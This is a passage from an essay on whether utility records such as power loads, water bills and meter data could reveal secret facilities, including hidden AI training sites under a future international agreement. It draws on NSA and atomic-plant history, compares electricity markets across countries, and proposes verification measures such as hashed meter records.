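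This does not prove that private utilities would have exposed a secret plant. The AEC needed money from Congress and had no strong reason to hide the plant's existence, so it never tested whether the companies would keep it secret.

### Who revealed the NSA's power shortage?

The NSA had more reason for secrecy, but its electricity problems became public anyway. Gorman reported in the Baltimore Sun that the agency was close to exceeding the power supply at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland (*NSA risking electrical overload*, 2006). Officials had foreseen the problem nearly a decade earlier. The NSA and the surrounding base were the largest customers of Baltimore Gas & Electric, a private utility, and used about as much power as the city of Annapolis (*Big Brother is coming*, Deseret News, 2009).

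In January 2007, the Washington Examiner's *The NSA is Powerless* (2007) gave a more exact figure, citing a new Sun report that the agency used 65 to 75 MW and expected to need another 10 to 15 MW by the fall. The article gives these figures in megawatt-hours, evidently by mistake. The 65 to 75 MW would be enough for 50,000 to 58,000 H100s, not counting cooling.

Current and former intelligence officials told Gorman about the shortage, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also discussed it with the Sun. They wanted the agency to fix it. Baltimore Gas & Electric did not have that reason to speak, because the agency was paying its bills.

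The NSA itself later published an environmental impact statement, *Utilities Upgrade Project at Fort George G. Meade, Maryland* (2009), describing a new substation and a plant that could supply the campus with emergency power. An analyst could use such a plant's capacity to estimate the load it had to support. The statement did not have to explain what the computers were doing.

### What did Utah's water bills reveal?

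The NSA built its next large data center in Bluffdale, Utah. Newspapers reported its location and $1.9 billion cost before construction was finished, and press reports in 2012 put its planned power demand at 65 MW. KSL reported that the center would need 1.7 million gallons of water a day when complete (*New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate*).

When the Salt Lake Tribune asked for the center's actual water use, the city of Bluffdale refused. An NSA official had told the city in a letter that outsiders could use the figures to work out the center's computing power, and from that how much intelligence it collected. Daily Kos quotes the letter, along with energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's objection that data centers use many different cooling methods. In March 2014, a state committee voted 5–0 to release the records (Fox News' *Utah city ordered to release NSA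 center water usage numbers*).

The records showed that the center typically used 2 to 4 million gallons a month, but 6.2 million in July 2013 (FOX 13, *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center*, 2014). At full size, it would have used about 53 million gallons that month. Either the center was running far below its planned capacity, or it needed much less water than planners had expected.

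Rough calculations show why Koomey was skeptical. If water use rose in proportion to power, 6.2 million gallons would imply a load of about 8 MW. A common industry average of 1.8 liters per kWh gives about 18 MW. Some of the water may also have gone to construction, since the center was reportedly still unfinished. The NSA was right that the figures revealed something about its computers, though not very much.

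The dollar amounts were even less informative. KSL reports that the NSA made minimum payments of about $29,000 to $32,000 a month, which covered more water than it used, so a verifier would need the number of gallons.

The Tribune could demand the water records under Utah's public records law because a city sold the water. The law does not cover Rocky Mountain Power, the private company that sold the electricity. Bluffdale later stopped sending appeals over records requests to the state committee, although its attorney said the change had nothing to do with the NSA (KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*).

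### Is silence enough to defeat a verifier?

The table compares what outsiders learned about the four facilities while the secrecy mattered.

| Facility | Load | Electricity supplier | What outsiders could learn | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1945 | 269 MW at its monthly peak | TVA and an on-site plant | That a large war plant existed | Its purpose, until August 1945 |
| Pike County, 1950s | 1,800 MW under contract | Company owned by private utilities | Existence, place, purpose and power supply | Technology and uranium output |
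| Fort Meade, 2006–07 | 65 to 75 MW | Baltimore Gas & Electric | Existence, place and approximate load | What the computers did |
| Utah, 2014 | 65 MW planned | Rocky Mountain Power | Existence, place and water use | Actual load and computing power |

There is no sign that any of these suppliers entered a false figure, though a successful forgery might have left no trace. The government focused on hiding what happened inside, which did not require the suppliers to change their records.

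Silence is also easier to organize than falsification. Each company can stay silent without knowing what the others have recorded, and its engineers can keep using the true figures to run the grid. If an order had a 0.9 chance of silencing eight companies but only a 0.5 chance of making them falsify their records together, the secret would have a 0.74 chance of lasting in the first case and 0.48 in the second, under the survival model. The 0.9 and 0.5 are invented, but an order to stay silent does seem more likely to work than an order to falsify.

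In many cases, a government would not have to order record-holders to keep a violation secret, because their silence may be enough. A verifier with no right to inspect sites or request records would see only what was already public, and American meter data are usually confidential even for an ordinary customer.

The verifier would be in a stronger position if the agreement gave it regular access to local records. A company ordered to stay silent would then have to refuse access, and the verifier could treat the refusal as a reason to inspect. The verifier might also be able to estimate the hidden load by comparing the electricity a substation delivered with the total used by the customers on the company's list. To prevent this, the government would need the company to falsify entries as well as stay silent.

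A government could avoid most of this by having a front company describe the site as something else in its first application for power, because the utility would then have no secret to keep.

The government could also admit that the site existed and call it a military facility, as it did with the NSA's data centers. Everyone would then know where the site was and roughly how much power it used, but the verifier would still need permission to go inside. An agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection but requires it to make every reasonable effort to show it is complying. Without an arrangement like this, a state could train a prohibited model at a site that appeared in every electricity record under its real name.

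## Is it the market or the political system that protects the record?

Most liberalized electricity markets are in democracies, which tend to have independent courts, a free press and statistics offices that ministers do not direct. Any of these, rather than the market, could explain why American or British electricity records seem credible. A verifier would need to separate the effect of the market from the effects of these institutions, because a country can reform its power market without becoming a democracy, as Russia did.

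In the survival model, a market increases the number of record-holders (n), while the political system has more influence on the chance that a common order binds them all (c). The table below gives the chance that a falsification by the state survives, again with q = 0.2, and with c assumed to be 0.1 in democracies and 0.9 under authoritarian rule. Markets start with eight record-holders and state utilities with one, and democracies add three more (an auditor, a regulator and a statistics office).

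| | Democracy | Authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liberalized market | 0.16 (Texas, Britain) | 0.74 (Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan until 2023) |
| State utility or single buyer | 0.45 (Quebec, South Korea) | 0.80 (Saudi Arabia, Qatar) |

With these invented inputs, a market lowers survival by 0.29 in a democracy but by only 0.06 under authoritarian rule. Real countries don't fit the table exactly. Turkey holds contested elections, for example, and France has a dominant state company in an open market. A c of 0.1 may also be too low for democracies, given their secrecy laws.

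### Who has challenged state power companies in democracies?

Hydro-Québec is owned by the province of Quebec and generates, transmits and sells most of the province's electricity. It publishes a lot of data and, according to its *History of electricity generation and consumption data in Québec*, sends the provincial regulator audited figures for every hour of the year. It checks its main calculation against an estimate that starts from customers' total needs. Those needs include grid losses, so the comparison could not reveal that one customer's bill was missing.

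Hydro-Québec also publishes monthly consumption by sector in each region. The 270 MW example site would add about 197 GWh a month, which an analyst could notice in a region with little industry. However, the company updates these data only once a year.

Hydro-Québec has few retail competitors, so most challenges have come from individuals and politicians. In May 1997, Lisa Binsse asked how full its reservoirs were. According to the decision by Quebec's access to information commission, *Binsse c. Hydro-Québec* (Laporte, 1998), the company used to publish the amount of energy in its reservoirs but stopped around the end of 1996, as the American wholesale market opened to competition. About 40 people still received the monthly figure.

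Competition gave Hydro-Québec, a state utility, a reason not to publish the figure. It argued that traders could use the figure to predict how much power it had to sell, and that a price change of just $1 per MWh could cost it $6 million. The commission accepted this argument and refused access.

Hydro-Québec lost a later case. In 2022, the professor Marie-Claude Prémont requested records of its 1967 discussions with an aluminum company. meadowlakeNOW's *Hydro-Québec fought to hide parts of 1960s records from Newfoundland government* (2026) reports that Hydro-Québec blacked out passages it said could harm current negotiations with a neighboring province. In July 2024, the commission ordered it to release the full text. Hydro-Québec then asked the commission, which refused, to remove parts of the ruling and have existing copies destroyed. Prémont won as an outsider with no money at stake,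 although it took about two years and the records were more than half a century old.

Politicians forced a different correction. CJAD 800's *Hydro-Quebec admits to years of overbilling* reports that an opposition party accused the company of overcharging customers by 1.4 billion Canadian dollars since 2008. In CJAD 800's *Hydro-Quebec says you are not being overbilled*, the company replied that customers had paid the approved rates for their electricity and that it had simply performed better than expected.

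The party later won power, and Global News reports that customers received refunds totaling 535 million Canadian dollars. But the same law weakened an outside check on the company by giving the government control of electricity rates. Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec simplifie la méthode de tarification de l'électricité* (2019) announced that the regulator would review them only every five years.

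France's EDF also belongs to the state, but it has competitors, and they have challenged it successfully. In 2014, France's highest administrative court annulled a 2012 order on household electricity prices after an association of rival retailers complained that the government was keeping EDF's prices too low. The government had to raise those prices retroactively. In 2022, EDF accepted a €300 million fine after its rival Engie complained that EDF had used data on its regulated customers to win business in the open market.

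Quebec and France both have a state power company and independent courts, so comparing them gives some support to the case for markets. EDF's rivals had a commercial reason to go to court that Prémont and Binsse lacked. But neither French case concerned a false meter reading.

France has also had a serious case of false technical records. The Le Creusot forge, owned by the state-controlled nuclear company Areva, made reactor parts for EDF. In 2016, after the nuclear regulator demanded a review, Areva reported irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965, including altered or missing test results. France's free press and independent courts had failed to expose the problem for decades, and so had EDF, even though it needed the parts to be safe.

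### Can a market produce reliable records under authoritarian rule?

Turkey broke up its state electricity company in 2001 and had transferred all 21 local distribution regions to private operators by 2013. A state company still runs the high-voltage grid. The power exchange, which private companies partly own, publishes both real-time and settlement figures for each plant's hourly output, so an outsider can compare the two.

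Turkey's inflation figures are less trusted than its electricity data. In January 2022, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistics office, weeks after it reported inflation of 36 percent. Independent economists had estimated a much higher rate, and the office had already filed a criminal complaint against their group. Electricity data may be more reliable because traders use them to settle accounts, or because the government has had less reason to falsify them.

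Turkish courts sometimes rule against power companies, but the government can change the law. In 2014, the country's top civil court found it unlawful to charge paying customers for electricity that others had stolen. Two years later, parliament authorized the charge and applied the new law to lawsuits already under way.

Kazakhstan sold or leased many of its power plants to private investors in the 1990s but kept the national grid. Officials estimated that unregistered cryptocurrency mines were drawing more than 1,000 MW in 2021, nearly four times the example site's load. The grid operator could see that demand had jumped, and parts of the country ran short of power.

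The authorities closed more than 100 mines in early 2022, after violent unrest and a break between the president and his predecessor. They linked some of the mines to powerful people, including a relative of the former president. The timing suggests that the owners had lost political protection, although the shortages alone would have justified a search.

In July 2023, Kazakhstan made a state company the single buyer of most wholesale power, which left fewer organizations with their own records of purchases from power plants. Russia's government went further by removing foreign owners and banning the publication of much of its electricity data.

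The table compares these countries with Quebec and France.

| | What outsiders can read | Who can challenge it | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec | Hourly totals, monthly use by sector and region | Regulator, auditors, access commission, politicians | Release of the 1967 records |
| EDF | National load and generation through the day, plant outages, company accounts | Competitors, regulators, auditors, French and EU courts | Higher prices after rivals sued |
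| Turkey | Hourly output by plant, consumption, prices | Traders, distributors, courts with limited independence | Court ruling that parliament later overrode |
| Kazakhstan | Market totals, grid company's audited accounts | Plant owners, neighboring grid operators | Closure of illegal mines |
| Russia | Very little since the government banned the publication of most electricity data | Private generators and retailers, at serious risk | Higher bills for mines on household accounts |

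None of these corrections exposed a load the government was hiding, so they are better evidence of who can win an ordinary dispute than of who would reveal a secret training site.

### What do night lights and transparency scores measure?

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, tested official economic growth against the growth of night-time light seen by satellites. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), uses a model that can be written as

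ln(GDP) = k₁ × ln(lights) + k₂ × autocracy + k₃ × autocracy × ln(lights) + country and year adjustments

If k₃ is positive, autocracies report more economic growth than democracies for the same growth in light. The final study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government reporting true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent.

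Another result in the draft is more relevant to electricity, namely that the exaggeration appeared in investment and government spending but not in exports, imports or private consumption. Trading partners keep their own trade figures, and household surveys provide a partial check on consumption. Martinez gives a similar explanation in an interview, Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022).

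This comparison holds the political system constant, because the same governments reported both the inflated and the accurate figures. It supports the idea that independent record-holders protect a record even under authoritarian rule. But trading partners are in other countries, so no single government can give orders to both sides of a trade. A domestic grid company and retailer are much less independent of the government.

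The study is also limited as evidence about power records because it measured average exaggeration of economic growth, and a government might treat electricity data differently. The relationship between light and growth could vary for reasons other than exaggeration, although Martinez tested several, including differences in urbanization and access to electricity. Night lights would not reveal the example site, since a windowless data center can use 270 MW and emit almost no light.

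Democracies misreport figures too. Chan and coauthors found that an overstatement of growth by about 1 percent was associated with a 0.5 percent increase in voters' support for the government. Argentina's elected government took control of the consumer price index in 2007, and for years the country published inflation figures that were far too low. Prices from online stores helped economists show the gap between official and actual inflation.

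Other researchers have measured how much governments publish. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014), in *Measuring Transparency*, created an index of the statistics that governments report to the World Bank. The updated version, by Hollyer, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency, Again*, covers 149 countries and 228 statistics. It estimates each country's transparency from the equation

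chance of reporting a statistic = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ + β × transparency)))

Here δ reflects how often countries report that statistic, and β reflects how strongly reporting it correlates with reporting other statistics. If δ is 0 and β is 1, a country with a transparency score of 1 has a 73 percent chance of reporting the statistic, and one with a score of −1 has a 27 percent chance. The World Bank and other organizations remove data that fail basic standards, but the index does not measure whether the remaining figures are true, so a government could raise its score by publishing plausible false numbers.

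Lee and White (2023) score electricity data from 39 economies in *Asia Data Transparency Report 2023*, written for the energy research group Ember. They rate each source on six criteria: detail by time, detail by place, detail by fuel, speed of publication, ease of use, and what other data are available. They average the six ratings, and an economy with several sources gets the score of its best one.

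Ember's *Not enough data for electricity needs and supply of 684 million people* rated only Australia, New Zealand, India, South Korea, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka "good" or "excellent". It rated China "acceptable". State companies dominated the power industry in South Korea, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, classed only Australia, New Zealand and South Korea among the six as free that year. These results suggest that neither a liberalized market nor a strong democracy is necessary for openness.

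An index from the Energy for Growth Hub (2025) offers similar evidence. It scores 23 emerging markets on what they disclose about power contracts, and Vietnam, a one-party state, was among the countries that had improved.

Ember's criteria assess how open the data are, but none tests whether the figures are true. The ratings also focus on generation. Bangladesh, for example, publishes each power plant's daily output, which would help a verifier check the total supply but would not reveal who used the power.

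A better test would compare regions with different market structures under the same national government. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses a related approach, comparing cities' reported economic output with their night lights. For electricity, a researcher could compare how long metering errors lasted in American states with and without retail competition.

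### Why might a free press not be enough?

A free press alone does not give anyone both the data to find a contradiction and a financial reason to seek a correction. Journalists can publish a contradiction but rarely have the meter readings that would reveal it. An electricity retailer's staff already have the company's accounts and have to explain unexpected charges. The British suppliers that overpaid because of Octopus's settlement error, for example, had a financial reason to get it corrected.

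The retailer still needs to be able to complain safely. If its owners could lose the company for embarrassing the government, they may prefer to pay a small extra charge rather than complain. Courts and a free press make a market's checks more effective, which is why the model gives such different results for the same number of companies.

A market offers much less protection against relabeling, because relabeling costs no retailer any money. Local residents, journalists and former employees may then be more useful to a verifier, and their ability to speak openly depends more on political freedom than on competition between power companies.

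### What could provide independence without a market?

A protected statistics office is one option. Ireland's office already uses meter readings from a state-owned grid company. To do this elsewhere, an office would need a legal right to the original readings, staff who could compare them with substation data, and a director whom ministers could not easily remove.

Such protection can fail even in a democracy. Andreas Georgiou, who headed Greece's statistics office, corrected the country's deficit figures to meet European standards. In 2017, a Greek court gave him a suspended prison sentence for sending them to the EU without his board's approval. An AI agreement could let a foreign body review any dismissal or prosecution of the officials responsible for the electricity records.

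Foreign counterparties are harder for a government to control. The foreign part-owners of Gulf power plants have their own generation records, and Hydro-Québec had to report its American sales to FERC every quarter even after it stopped publishing its energy reserves. These records cover production or trade, so they rarely identify a domestic customer. The parties to an agreement could create better records by hiring a foreign company to own and read a second set of meters at the largest customers' connections. The government would then need that company's help to falsify both sets of readings.

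Regularly depositing copies of the data abroad could expose later changes, which are common even without cheating. When Hollyer and colleagues compared the data behind the two versions of their index, about 10 percent of the entries for the same countries and years were in one version but missing from the other. An old copy can also preserve data that is later deleted. Lee and White report that an Indian government site deletes its daily figures for individual plants after a month.

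A country that did not want to send its meter readings abroad could deposit a hash of them instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. One day of 15-minute readings for the 1,000 largest customers would contain 96,000 numbers, but a typical hash would be only 64 characters long. The verifier could not recover the readings from the hash. If it later suspected a site, it could ask for the original file and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

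If the utility hashed each customer's readings separately, it could show the verifier one site's readings without revealing the others. It would also need to record the reason for every correction, because honest companies often revise meter data. The verifier would still need some meters of its own to catch readings that were false from the start.
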